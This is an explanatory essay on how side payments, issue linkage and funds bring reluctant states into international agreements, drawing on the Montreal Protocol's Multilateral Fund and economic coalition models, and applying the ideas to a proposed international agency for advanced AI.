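# Side payments and issue linkage used to bring reluctant states into international agreements, and their use for an AI agency

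## Why states stay out of agreements and what an inducement must do

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1989 China and India, which together had about 40% of the world's population, warned that they would not sign it unless developed countries paid much of their costs. Neither country had signed when negotiators met again in London in June 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990).

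States that want an agreement can answer such a refusal with an inducement, which is anything of value offered to a state on condition that it joins the agreement or stays in it. The simplest inducement is money, but governments have also offered technology, extra time to comply, a share of profits, access to markets and promises of protection, in agreements on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, climate, biodiversity and trade. Researchers and officials have now proposed an international agency to set rules for the most advanced AI systems, and some of the states whose membership would matter most also have reasons to stay out.

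### How a state joins a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the rules for joining treaties (text in UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). A state joins most large treaties in two steps. Its representative first signs, which shows that the government is willing to go on, and the state later formally consents by ratifying. The gap between the two gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, as the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. A state that has signed but not ratified is not bound by the treaty's obligations, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

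A state that joins a treaty after others have negotiated and signed it does so by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. By 1990 this was the step open to China and India, and the Roanoke Times reported that June that they "had refused to accede".

A state's consent to a treaty binds it only once the treaty enters into force. Unless the text or the negotiators provide otherwise, that requires the consent of every negotiating state, which would give each one a veto. Drafters therefore usually set an entry-into-force threshold, which is a fixed number of ratifications that must sometimes include a certain category of states. A state that has consented, and for which the treaty is in force, is a party. Any other state is a "third State", and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent.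 The one exception is that a treaty's rule can come to bind third states if states generally recognize it as customary law.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A state can also disown its consent if another negotiating state bribed its representative, but the Convention's complete list of grounds for invalidity does not include paying the state itself. So the backers of a treaty have to give the other states a reason to want it. Neumayer (2001), in *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation*, calls an agreement self-enforcing if it survives under these conditions, with no outside authority that can make states sign or comply.

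### Four reasons to stay out

Sometimes a state stays out of a treaty because it would lose more than it gains by joining. In 1987 one manufacturer expected substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and solvents at the center of the ozone treaty, to cost two to five times as much as the originals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. A poor country would have paid that premium out of a small budget. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) adds two drawbacks that aren't financial. A state loses some freedom to respond to unexpected shocks, and it damages its reputation if it later breaks the agreement. The natural response to this kind of reluctance is a side payment that covers the incremental cost, meaning the extra cost a state bears because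 it complies. A grace period, which delays the obligation for some members, also helps by putting off the expense.

There is decent evidence that helping states with costs brings them into agreements. Bernauer and colleagues compared more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that those with provisions for financial, technical or other assistance drew substantially more ratifications. Treaties with more specific obligations drew fewer. Monitoring and enforcement, which many scholars expected to deter states, made no significant difference. However, the comparison covers only completed treaties, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never have produced one. It also provides little evidence about security treaties, where an inspector may see things that a government badly wants to hide.

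A state can also gain from a treaty and still prefer to stay outside it. The ozone layer, for example, shields everyone from ultraviolet radiation, including people whose governments did nothing to protect it. Economists call such a benefit a public good because nobody can withhold it from those who did not contribute. A state that enjoys the benefit without contributing is free riding. Neumayer distinguishes external free riding, which means never signing, from internal free riding, which means signing and then not complying. Members could retaliate by polluting more, but the pollution would harm them too. The free rider can guess that they will not retaliate, or that they will soon prefer to stop and negotiate a new agreement.

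A club good, a benefit that members can withhold from non-members, helps bring in free riders. The results of a treaty's joint research program are an example. The economist Scott Barrett argues that excluding non-parties from such research gives states a reason to ratify, a point that Bernauer and colleagues take up. Linking the treaty to another issue that the free rider cares about can also help. Cash can too, but the payment must be larger because it now has to match the value of free riding.

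A state that fears a rival is harder to win over with money. President Trump has resisted stronger regulation of AI, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on the technology "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Beijing in turn accuses Washington of trying to build an AI monopoly. A government that thinks this way mainly fears that joining would make it lose ground, and how much it would lose depends on whether its rival accepts the same limits. Money does little to offset that loss, particularly when both rivals are rich. The useful offers are restraint by the rival that the state can verify, and security assurances, which are promises to protect a state or not to attack it. A clause that delays entry into force until both rivals ratify is strictly a matter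 of drafting rather than an offer, but it removes the risk of being the only one bound.

Some states also stay out because they distrust rules that others wrote. In March 1989 Liu Ming-pu, vice chairman of China's State Commission for Environmental Protection, called for a "more equitable formula" for the amounts of CFCs that developing countries could use, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989). Even after the United States agreed to extra funding in 1990, developing countries held out for more say in how the money was spent. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a similar demand about AI in November 2026, saying that every country should be able to build, test and use it on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

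Votes and seats on the governing body answer this complaint better than a larger payment does. Benefit sharing may also help, because giving other states access to a technology or resource, or part of the income from it, makes them more like part-owners. Fair procedures for settling disputes also seem to matter, since Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with such procedures gained more ratifications.

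Reluctant states often have several of these reasons at once. In 1989, China objected to both the cost and the formula, so a fund with no change in who controlled it would have met only one of the two objections.

### The participation condition

All of this fits into one inequality. Write *B* for the benefit that a state gets as a member, *C* for its cost of compliance, *I* for the value of the inducement, and *O* for its outside option, which is what it gets if it does not join. The state joins willingly only if

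*B* − *C* + *I* ≥ *O*

and the smallest inducement that will do is therefore *O* − (*B* − *C*), or nothing if that figure is negative.

Suppose a treaty cuts a pollutant that drifts across borders. By joining, one state would get cleaner air worth $10 million a year and spend $8 million on compliance, for a net gain of $2 million. If it stays out, the others will go ahead anyway, and it will get $7 million worth of cleaner air for free, so it stays out. To join, it needs at least $5 million a year, the difference between the two outcomes. An adviser who compared membership only with having no treaty would wrongly conclude that the state needs no payment. If the backers paid its whole compliance cost of $8 million, the state would be $3 million better off joining than staying out.

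The backers should pay only if the state's compliance is worth more to them than the inducement. If it is worth $9 million a year, any inducement between $5 million and $9 million leaves both sides better off, and they can bargain over the exact amount. If it is worth only $4 million, the backers should leave the state outside. Models of stable coalitions, which calculate how many states an agreement can keep as members at once, extend this arithmetic to groups and tend to give more pessimistic results.

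Small changes in the setting greatly change the inducement a state needs. If the treaty would collapse without this state, there is nothing to free-ride on, so *O* falls to zero and the state joins without payment. The same happens if the benefit is a club good that members can withhold from outsiders. If the state has a rival, and accepting limits while the rival stays free would cost it a further $30 million a year in lost position, the necessary inducement rises from $5 million to $35 million. It falls back to $5 million if the rival joins under the same limits, and the rival's ratification would be worth more to this state than any plausible fund.

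The condition has to keep holding after the state joins. Many treaties let a party withdraw, and a state that received all its money in the first year would face the original choice again in the second, between $2 million inside the agreement and $7 million outside. Members also have an incentive to cheat. With an inducement of $5 million, an honest member ends up with $7 million a year, while one that takes the money and spends nothing on compliance gets $12 million, made up of the inducement and $7 million in benefits from other states' efforts to clean the air. These are reasons to pay in installments, after someone has checked that the work was done.

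These figures are all less certain in practice than on paper. Neumayer calls the assumptions behind this kind of analysis rather restrictive, including the assumption that a state acts as a single rational decision-maker facing known payoffs. Governments have factions, and a legislature may refuse to ratify what a minister signed. Nobody outside a government knows its true *O*, and a state that expects to be paid has an incentive to exaggerate it.

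### Side payments, linked issues and penalties

An inducement can be a side payment or an issue linkage. A side payment is a transfer of money, goods or technology from states that want the agreement to a state that would otherwise stay out. Issue linkage settles two separate matters together, so that one state makes a concession on the first in return for a concession on the second. For example, an upstream country might agree to clean up a river if its downstream neighbor lowers a tariff on its fruit. Neither government pays the other, and the deal works because each cares more about the concession it receives than the one it makes. Economists of the 1990s sometimes took credit for the idea of issue linkage, but Neumayer traces it to earlier work on negotiation and international regimes, going back to 1964.

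A penalty on outsiders, such as a trade sanction, lowers the other side of the inequality, *O*. In the pollution case, a sanction that costs outsiders $3 million a year cuts the outside option to $4 million and the necessary inducement to $2 million. A sanction of $5 million makes any inducement unnecessary. Neumayer reasonably counts sanctions as a form of issue linkage, since they tie trade to pollution. But the difference between a penalty and an inducement matters to the state. A large enough penalty can push it into a treaty that leaves it poorer than it would have been with no treaty at all, whereas it can always turn down an inducement and be where it was.

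Backers also have to deliver an inducement if it works, but they have to carry out a penalty only if the threat fails, which makes penalties look less burdensome. A threat won't work, however, if carrying it out would hurt the backers more than backing down would. Penalties also do nothing to reassure a state that already distrusts the rules, and may confirm its suspicions.

### What an AI agency would do

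An AI agency would be an international organization that sets rules for advanced AI and checks that its members follow them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that academics, companies and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, proposed one in 2023, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In one version, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), any developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of computation would face audits of its models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. The agency's backers would need the rival AI powers, above all the United States and China, because these states have the most advanced systems and neither is likely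 to accept limits alone. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts with an executive council of just those two, and its notes acknowledge that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security and economic interests. The backers would also need states that build no advanced AI, because checking compliance across the global supply chain for AI chips takes cooperation from many countries, and a developer that disliked the rules could look for a country that had not joined. These states could enjoy protection from a dangerous AI system without joining, since it is largely a public good, but many of them want computing power, which is a club good and can be reserved for members. Xinhua reported that at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged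 states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

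## How much participation side payments can buy

A treaty's backers have to meet the participation condition for every member at once, with money from some of those members. The paying states can leave too, and if one does, the others may keep paying without it. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how large an agreement can grow under these conditions, focusing mostly on climate change. Their answers range from three states to nearly the whole world, depending largely on how different the states are and on what each expects the others to do if it leaves.

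### When an agreement holds together

An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. In making this comparison, each state assumes that no other state's membership will change. According to *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008), this test comes from a 1983 study of cartels, and economists later applied it to environmental treaties.

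The test is hard to pass, even in a simple case. Suppose that all states are identical, that each loses 1 for every unit of pollution anyone emits, and that cutting *x* units costs a state *x*²/2. A state acting alone cuts 1 unit. Three states acting as a group each count the benefit to all three, so each cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5. If one of them leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit and saves 4. The other two then cut only 2 units each, so total cuts fall from 9 units to 5, and the state that left loses 4, which cancels out its saving. In a group of four, a state that leaves saves 7.5 and loses only 6, so it is better off leaving. The largest stable group therefore has three members, however many states there are in the world.

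Payments can't hold the group of four together, because every member would gain by leaving and so has nothing to spare for the others. If states differ, some members may gain enough to compensate the rest. A state gets *M* as a member and *F* if it leaves while the others stay. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge prove that payments can keep every member in if and only if the members' total *M* exceeds their total *F*. So one can work out how large an agreement can get without first settling who pays whom.

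Some real treaties have far more than three members. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) contrasts the standard models, in which only small coalitions are stable and they achieve little, with existing agreements that have higher participation and more success. Side payments are one possible explanation for the difference.

### The Chander–Tulkens rule

In 1995 Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed a rule for dividing the bill, and most later models use something similar, according to Sælen, in *Side-payments*. The rule reimburses every state for the extra cost it bears under the agreement, and charges every state a share of the total in proportion to the damage that pollution does to it. A state's net payment is therefore

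*T* = *E* − *s* × (sum of all states' *E*)

where *E* is its own extra cost and *s* its share of the damage. A positive *T* means that it receives money, and a negative one that it pays.

Suppose three states would spend an extra 10, 20 and 30 on cutting pollution, and suffer 50%, 30% and 20% of the damage it causes. If they split the total cost of 60 according to their shares of the damage, they owe 30, 18 and 12. The first state therefore pays 20 on top of the 10 it spends on its own cuts, and the second and third receive 2 and 18. If damage rises in proportion to pollution, each state's share of the costs now equals its share of the benefits, so every member gains from an agreement whose total benefits exceed its total costs.

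States may still prefer free riding to membership. The rule keeps everyone in only if each state believes that the whole agreement would dissolve if it left. Barrett and other critics doubt that it would, since the remaining members would hurt themselves by giving up. The argument was still open a decade later, when *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens 2006) discussed two competing concepts of stability in the field.

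Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, tested the rule and two other standard ways of dividing gains numerically, without assuming a collapse, and found that none of the three guaranteed a stable coalition. Colmer got better results with a kind of rule that first gives each member what it would have earned as a free rider and then divides whatever is left. In these calculations, such a rule supported larger coalitions the more the states differed.

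The Chander–Tulkens rule is also politically awkward because it charges countries by damage, and poor countries are generally more vulnerable to climate change. They therefore pay a large share of the bill, and in some models they end up compensating rich countries. But fairer rules can reduce participation. Sælen cites a model of 12 world regions in which allocating emission permits by current emissions produced stable coalitions, while more equitable formulas did not.

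### Why it matters how much states differ

Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) argues that side payments work best between unlike states. In Barrett's model, rich and poor countries choose either to pollute or to cut pollution, and the rich have higher costs and higher benefits. Payments make almost no difference if the countries are alike, but if they differ strongly, payments allow a stable agreement that can include all the poor countries and a substantial share of the rich ones.

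Suppose, for example, that there are two rich states and four poor ones. Whenever any state acts, each rich state gains 6 and each poor state gains 1. Acting costs a rich state 10 and a poor state 8, so no state would act alone. Only the rich states make payments.

A poor state that acts spends 8 and gets 1 back, so it needs 7. Neither rich state would pay 7 for a gain of 6. If they split the payment, each spends 3.5 and gains 6, which leaves it 2.5 ahead on every poor state that joins, or 10 ahead on all four. The rich states also act themselves, which brings each of them 12 at a cost of 10, a further gain of 2. Each is therefore 12 better off than with no agreement.

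If one rich state left, the other would have to make the whole payment of 7 for a gain of 6, so it would stop paying, and it would stop acting too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 12, so both rich states stay and all six states act.

If the rich states' gain rises to 8, each gets 24 when both stay. But if one leaves, the other is now willing to keep paying all four poor states 7 each by itself, though it won't bear the cost of acting at home. The state that leaves pays nothing and gains 8 from each of the four, or 32 in total, compared with 24 if it stays.

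| | Rich states gain 6 | Rich states gain 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What a rich state gets if both stay | 12 | 24 |
| What it gets if it leaves | 0 | 32 |
| States that act in the end | 6 | 4 |

So fewer states act when action is worth more. The full agreement holds only because each payer knows that the other can't manage alone, and with these costs that requires the rich states' gain to be between 5 and 7. The dispute over Chander and Tulkens matters here because if the whole agreement would collapse whenever any state left, the rich states would compare 24 with 0 and stay.

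Barrett's model is also fragile. *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"* (Fujita 2006) showed that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually does not hold. According to Sælen, the large agreement exists only within a very narrow range of values, and Barrett's own numerical example is not stable. The general point about differences between states still holds, but much of the optimism is no longer justified.

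Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge studied which differences between states affect how much participation side payments can buy. In their model, states can choose any level of emissions, as the identical states did above, but differ in one respect at a time. When they differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, side payments buy very little participation. A high-cost state can pay one low-cost state to cooperate, but no more states join. A state's willingness to pay for cuts abroad depends on the harm it avoids, and having expensive power plants to replace at home does not increase that harm.

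Side payments can buy much more participation when some states suffer more damage than others. Suppose pollution hurts one state five times as much as it hurts each of the others. With three of the others in the agreement, each would need a payment of 21.5 (in the units used earlier) to stay, for a total of 64.5. The high-damage state can afford this because it is 70.5 better off inside the agreement than outside. Adding a fourth would raise the total payment to 112 but the high-damage state's gain only to 92, so it could not afford to pay all four. To support an agreement of ten, the high-damage state has to suffer somewhere between 15 and 20 times as much as each of the others.

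Adding a second payer unexpectedly makes cooperation harder. If two high-damage states share the bill, an agreement of ten states requires them to suffer about 130 times as much damage as the others. Three such states cannot hold together, because each would rather leave the other two to pay. These thresholds deserve some caution, because Sælen notes that Glanemann (2012) claimed in a comment, *Can international environmental cooperation be bought*, that the published version contained errors. Weikard (2005) supports the broad result, finding in a model where every state is different that payments can hold all of them together if one state benefits enough.

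### Waiting for an offer

These models assume that a state joins whenever the payment is large enough, and that offering payment does no harm. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, argue that the offer can do harm, because a state that might have joined without payment has less reason to join if it can stay outside and be paid.

In one model, some states join an agreement to cut emissions without compensation, and then pay the rest to cut as well. The states are identical, except that the penalty for staying out, such as embarrassment or exclusion from a trade deal, may differ between them. The penalty grows as more states join, and this pressure can bring in many members when there are no payments. If there are payments, though, a state that joins has to help pay all those that didn't, while a state that stays out is fully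 compensated for its cuts.

In Hoel and Schneider's numerical example, offering side payments can greatly reduce the number of states that join. If there are eight states or fewer, all of them join either way. With 20 states, 14 join without payments and only 3 with them. With 100 states, 54 join without payments and 3 with them. The states that receive money do cut their emissions, but not by enough to make up for the lower participation. In one case with 100 states, the ideal cut in emissions is 60%, but the states achieve about 18% without payments and about 2% with them.

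Hoel and Schneider warn against basing policy on an example, and Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge object that the result depends critically on how the model treats the cost of staying out. Hoel and Schneider's model also assumes that payments go to anyone who hasn't joined, including states that would have joined anyway. In Barrett's model, the poor countries would never join unpaid, so offering them payment doesn't lose any members who would have joined without it. Payments should therefore be limited to states that clearly would not join otherwise. Income is a crude way to identify these states, but it is harder to fake than a state's own account of its costs.

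### Free riding among the payers

Paying reluctant states to act creates the problem of getting other states to pay. Sælen, drawing on earlier work by Finus, points out that a recipient that breaks the deal loses its future payments, while a payer that breaks it can pollute more and also keep its money. Payers can reduce this problem by putting money in advance into a common fund, which recipients draw on as they meet their commitments.

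How much each payer expects to spend also affects whether it takes part. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Does It Pay to Play?*, model donors that first decide whether to join a funding body, which then bargains with one recipient. The more the donors need the project, the more the recipient can demand, and the fewer donors join. If the recipient badly needs the project too, it demands less and more donors join. Benefits that only participating donors receive, such as export opportunities, also lead more donors to join.

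Ecuador's government offered to leave about a fifth of the country's oil untouched beneath the Yasuní National Park in return for $3.6 billion. The plan needed $350 million a year, and in 2009 Germany and Spain together committed to set aside $70 million. Everyone who valued the forest's biodiversity could hope that somebody else would pay to protect it, and not enough other donors followed. By October 2013 the scheme had failed and parliament had approved drilling.

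The design of a fund can strengthen or weaken the temptation to free ride. *The strategic dimension of financing global public goods* (Kornek and Edenhofer, 2020) compares three designs and finds that a fund of fixed size, such as the Green Climate Fund, does least to deter free riding. If a member leaves, the others divide the same money among fewer states and have, if anything, more reason to act, so the leaver loses little. The best design compensates members whose total costs are above average. If a member leaves this kind of fund, the others have one fewer state to share their costs with, so they do less (half as much in the simplest version), which hurts the leaver.

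That result holds for identical states, the case in which Barrett's payments achieved almost nothing. Barrett's payments reward states for joining, while a cost-sharing fund changes how much every member does and how sharply the others cut back if one leaves. But the fund has to reimburse large sums reliably, and a legislature that must approve its country's contribution every year might refuse.

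### What it might cost for the climate

Sælen's simulation estimates the sums involved. It covers 168 countries, treating the European Union as a single actor, and uses real data on their emissions, economies and vulnerability to climate change. One or a few "enthusiasts" start a climate club whose members each spend 1% of GDP on cutting emissions. They then approach other countries one by one, starting with the best value for money, and pay each just enough to cover its net cost of joining. Recruitment stops when no remaining country is worth the payment it would need.

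The outcome depends heavily on the benefit-cost ratio, which is the damage a worldwide club avoids divided by what the club spends. The table gives the results for a ratio of 3 when only the founders pay.

| Founders | Founders' own share of global emissions | Share the club ends up covering | Payments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 48% | $40 billion |
| United States | 14% | 67% | $65 billion |
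| European Union | 9% | 63% | $66 billion |
| United States and EU | 23% | 87% | $128 billion |
| China, United States and EU | 50% | 95% | $201 billion |

At a ratio of 2, all these clubs fail except the one with all three founders, which covers 85% of emissions for $115 billion a year. If new members help pay for later ones, a ratio of 3 is enough for almost universal participation, with net payments of roughly $190 billion to $280 billion a year. Clubs can succeed at these ratios mainly because countries differ in emissions, wealth and vulnerability. If countries were the same in all three, the minimum ratio for any club to succeed would be 34 instead of 1.8.

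If no country may pay a richer one, a club started by China shrinks by about half, but a club started by the United States and the EU together hardly changes. Rich countries that don't want to join are expensive to bring in under any rule. At a ratio of 2, Japan alone would need $48 billion a year.

Sælen's results are much more optimistic than those of other simulations. In one that Sælen cites, even the best possible payments could not keep the United States, China and the 15 countries then in the EU together in an ambitious coalition. Much of the difference comes from Sælen's assumption that the founding enthusiasts leave only if the club makes them worse off than having no club. A self-interested state would also consider whether the club could continue without it. In the example with a gain of 8, both rich states would stay under Sælen's assumption, but one would leave under the usual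 assumption. Sælen's simulation is therefore better evidence of how much participation committed payers could buy than of whether such payers exist.

The choice of recipients is also a political problem. A club started by China and the United States would have to send money to India, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, among others, and it isn't easy to imagine the legislature or public in either country accepting the full list. But the sums are not vastly larger than what governments have promised. In 2009 developed countries set a goal of mobilizing $100 billion a year for climate action in poorer countries by 2020, and Sælen argues that this much could buy substantial cooperation if recipients had to cut emissions to get it.

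### Funds in actual treaties

Evidence from real agreements is more modest but supports the same conclusion. Researchers who tracked how 154 countries ratified 178 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2011 found that countries were more likely to join a treaty that included a fund. They were even more likely to join if contributions to the fund were voluntary or if it paid only a select group of members. The advantage of selective funds fits Hoel and Schneider's warning, since a state outside the eligible group has no payment to hold out for.

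The size of the effect is hard to measure, however, because negotiators choose which treaties get a fund. They may add one where they expect resistance, and a comparison with easier treaties would then understate the fund's effect. Or they may add one where rich governments already care enough about the problem to pay, and that enthusiasm could attract members by itself. The researchers controlled for each treaty's subject, other promises of assistance and countries' wealth, but these controls don't measure how much diplomatic effort went into winning over a particular state.

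Ratification is also a weak measure of success. A rich state can easily join a treaty with voluntary contributions because it doesn't have to pay anything. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund requires contributions from developed countries, so their governments know when they join that they will have to pay.

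## Paying the cost of compliance under the Montreal Protocol

Developed countries have paid into the Multilateral Fund since 1991 to cover developing countries' costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol. It was the first common fund that governments set up to help developing countries deal with a global environmental problem. China and India announced their support for the treaty in the same week that negotiators agreed to create the fund, and almost every other developing country has since joined. This makes the fund the most encouraging precedent for side payments, but its effect is hard to isolate because the protocol also banned trade with non-members and substitutes for CFCs reached the market in the same few years.

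### The bargain with China and India

In the 1987 text, negotiators recognized that developing countries would need money and technology, but did not settle who would provide them. They also let these countries delay compliance for ten years, but few of the large ones joined. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counts only three major CFC users in the developing world that joined before the London negotiations: Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

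The countries that had not joined the Protocol were not yet doing much damage. In June 1990 Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told delegates that the existing parties accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The worry was that the other countries' use would grow, and by one estimate from the time, China and India alone would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The developed countries were therefore paying largely to prevent future pollution.

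The dispute peaked at a conference in London in March 1989 and in the talks that followed. China and India argued that the countries that had done most of the damage should do most to repair it, and that poverty and disease were more urgent problems for their own governments (Tieszen, 2010, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*). Early estimates were that China needed $1.4 billion in aid and India almost $2 billion.

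Negotiators at first discussed much smaller sums. A working group budgeted $240 million to $260 million for the first three years, according to UNEP's *The proposed tripartite functions In the Funding Mechanisms for Montreal Protocol* (1990). About $120 million was for investments in countries that had already joined, and another $100 million to $120 million was for a longer list of countries that included India, China and Brazil. The rest was for technical assistance and a committee. A later American estimate put the total at $150 million to $200 million.

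At the London meeting of June 1990, governments created an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. According to Tieszen, China and India had made ratification conditional on the higher figure of $240 million. Each side's commitment therefore depended on the other's. Britain also made part of its pledge conditional, offering at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

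Hoel and Schneider warn that setting money aside for countries outside an agreement can reward them for waiting to join. The London fund largely avoided this problem because the more than 20 developing countries that had already joined could receive assistance on the same terms as latecomers.

China announced its support on June 28, and India followed a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, had clashed with the United States during the talks, but now said she would urge her government to join. Some critics at home thought she should have used India's leverage to get more. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

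### How the fund pays

The parties set the fund's budget for three years at a time. Developed countries divide the bill according to the UN scale of assessments, the formula for sharing the UN's own costs. In the first period, the bill came to $53.3 million a year, and no country paid more than 25% of it. The United States owed $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million and the Soviet Union $6.3 million. A donor could provide up to a fifth of its share as direct aid to a particular country, if the aid met the fund's criteria. Contributions had to come on top of other aid, and the fund could not commit money it had not yet received.

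A recipient government begins with a country programme, which sets out how it will comply with the protocol. Once the fund's executive committee has approved the programme, the government proposes projects and works on them with international agencies. Under the original division of labor, the World Bank managed investments, the UN Development Programme helped with feasibility studies and technical assistance, and UNEP handled research and information. The committee decided on any project that cost more than $500,000 and reviewed disagreements about smaller ones.

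The fund pays only the agreed incremental cost. In 1990 governments listed what this could include: converting equipment, retiring a plant early, buying patents, retraining workers and paying more for substitute chemicals. The fund covers higher running costs only for a transition period. Its officials must choose the most cost-effective option, check for double counting and take account of any savings.

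Suppose a refrigerator factory stops using CFCs. It spends $1.2 million on new equipment and $200,000 on licenses and retraining, and the substitute costs an extra $150,000 a year. If the fund covers that extra cost for two years, the total is $1.7 million. But the new equipment also saves $200,000 in energy over those two years, so the incremental cost is $1.5 million. If the owner doubles the factory's capacity at the same time, the fund does not pay for the expansion.

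As in the earlier example of a pollution treaty, paying the whole cost can give a state more than it needs to join. But accountants can check the cost of compliance, though not a state's outside option. Donors who pay the full incremental cost give up some money, but they avoid haggling with each government over the least it would accept. Tieszen reports that funded projects generated profits for participating firms, which suggests that some overpayment did occur.

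Paying the correct cost of converting one factory may not help the ozone layer if the country is building others. In 1996 China applied for money to convert a plant that made halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building other plants to increase its output. DeSombre explains that the rules allowed this because officials assessed each plant separately. The committee eventually disallowed such funding and required a state to show that its overall consumption would fall before it could receive money to close or convert a production plant. It also refused to pay for closing or converting any plant built after August 1995. Without that cutoff, a country could have built a plant expecting the fund to pay later to close it.

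### Equal votes for donors and recipients

The executive committee has 14 members, seven from developing countries and seven from developed ones. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. When all 14 vote, any four members from one group can block a decision. The United States supplied a quarter of the first budget but had only one vote. This gave it much less power than it has at the World Bank, where votes depend mainly on financial shares.

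Several developing countries told the London meeting that they wanted the fund to answer directly to the treaty's members through a committee. One major potential contributor wanted no new bureaucracy and preferred to rely on existing agencies. As a compromise, the World Bank ran the investment program under the committee's authority.

Negotiators also changed how members adjust the treaty. A large enough majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical, and its decision binds even the states that voted against it. Before 1990, that majority had to include parties responsible for at least half of the members' consumption, which gave the heaviest users the most influence. Under the London Amendment, it must include majorities of both developing and developed countries. China and India could therefore join with less fear that rich countries would later impose a faster schedule, although the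 two could not block one by themselves.

The fund could still make decisions under equal voting. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work program the agencies had submitted, because the programs were confusing and overlapped. The agencies then coordinated better. Consensus has held across the protocol as a whole. In July 2026, according to UNEP, an official warned delegates that two countries' competing nominations for one seat on a compliance committee might force a vote. A vote would have been the first failure to reach consensus in the protocol's history.

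### Was technology a condition of compliance?

Even with funding, a factory could not switch to a substitute if a foreign company owned the patent and refused to sell. The last days of the London talks centered on this problem. One developing country's delegate complained that rich countries said they could not guarantee transfers of harmless technology, even though they could pass laws to stop exports of harmful technology. Another delegation wanted the technology free of charge. But companies in developed countries had invested millions of dollars in substitutes and expected to profit from them.

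The compromise in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reach developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". Nobody has to give technology away, and a government whose companies refuse to license it can reply that no further step was practicable.

Developing countries received firmer language in Article 5, which says that their capacity to comply, and their implementation of the controls, "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and technology transfer. Each side could choose the reading it preferred, either as a legal condition, under which a country owes nothing until the help arrives, or as a statement that poor countries cannot comply without it.

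Under the procedure attached to this clause, a developing country may notify the treaty's secretariat if it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the promised money or technology did not arrive. The members must then discuss the case at their next meeting, and until that meeting nobody can start noncompliance proceedings against the country. Any longer suspension needs the members' agreement, which in a vote means separate majorities of donors and recipients. A recipient can therefore delay enforcement and force a public discussion of the donors' failure, but it cannot release itself from its obligations.

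This protection mattered because the $240 million was only a first installment. China and India together had estimated needs of more than $3 billion, and no legislature could have promised that much in 1990. The two countries had to accept indefinite obligations in return for a three-year budget, so they wanted some recourse if the money stopped.

### What the fund has cost

By early 1999 developed countries had contributed more than $847 million, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. A decade later the fund had supplied over $2.5 billion. Tieszen reports that China had received $851 million of this, about a third, by July 2009. That was well below the early estimate of $1.4 billion, and the gap is larger after adjusting for inflation.

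China's tonnage was also relatively cheap to eliminate. Among countries that received more than $10 million, China accounted for 59% of the tonnes the fund had agreed to phase out, far more than its share of the money. The average cost was roughly $3,300 a tonne. India was the second-largest beneficiary, with 13% of the tonnage. The fund put efficiency ahead of an equal division among countries, which favored states with large factories, where one conversion could eliminate hundreds of tonnes.

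The fund now also helps countries reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate. Governments agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to phase them down. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) lists first-stage plans for HFCs in 91 countries, with total funding of $174.5 million.

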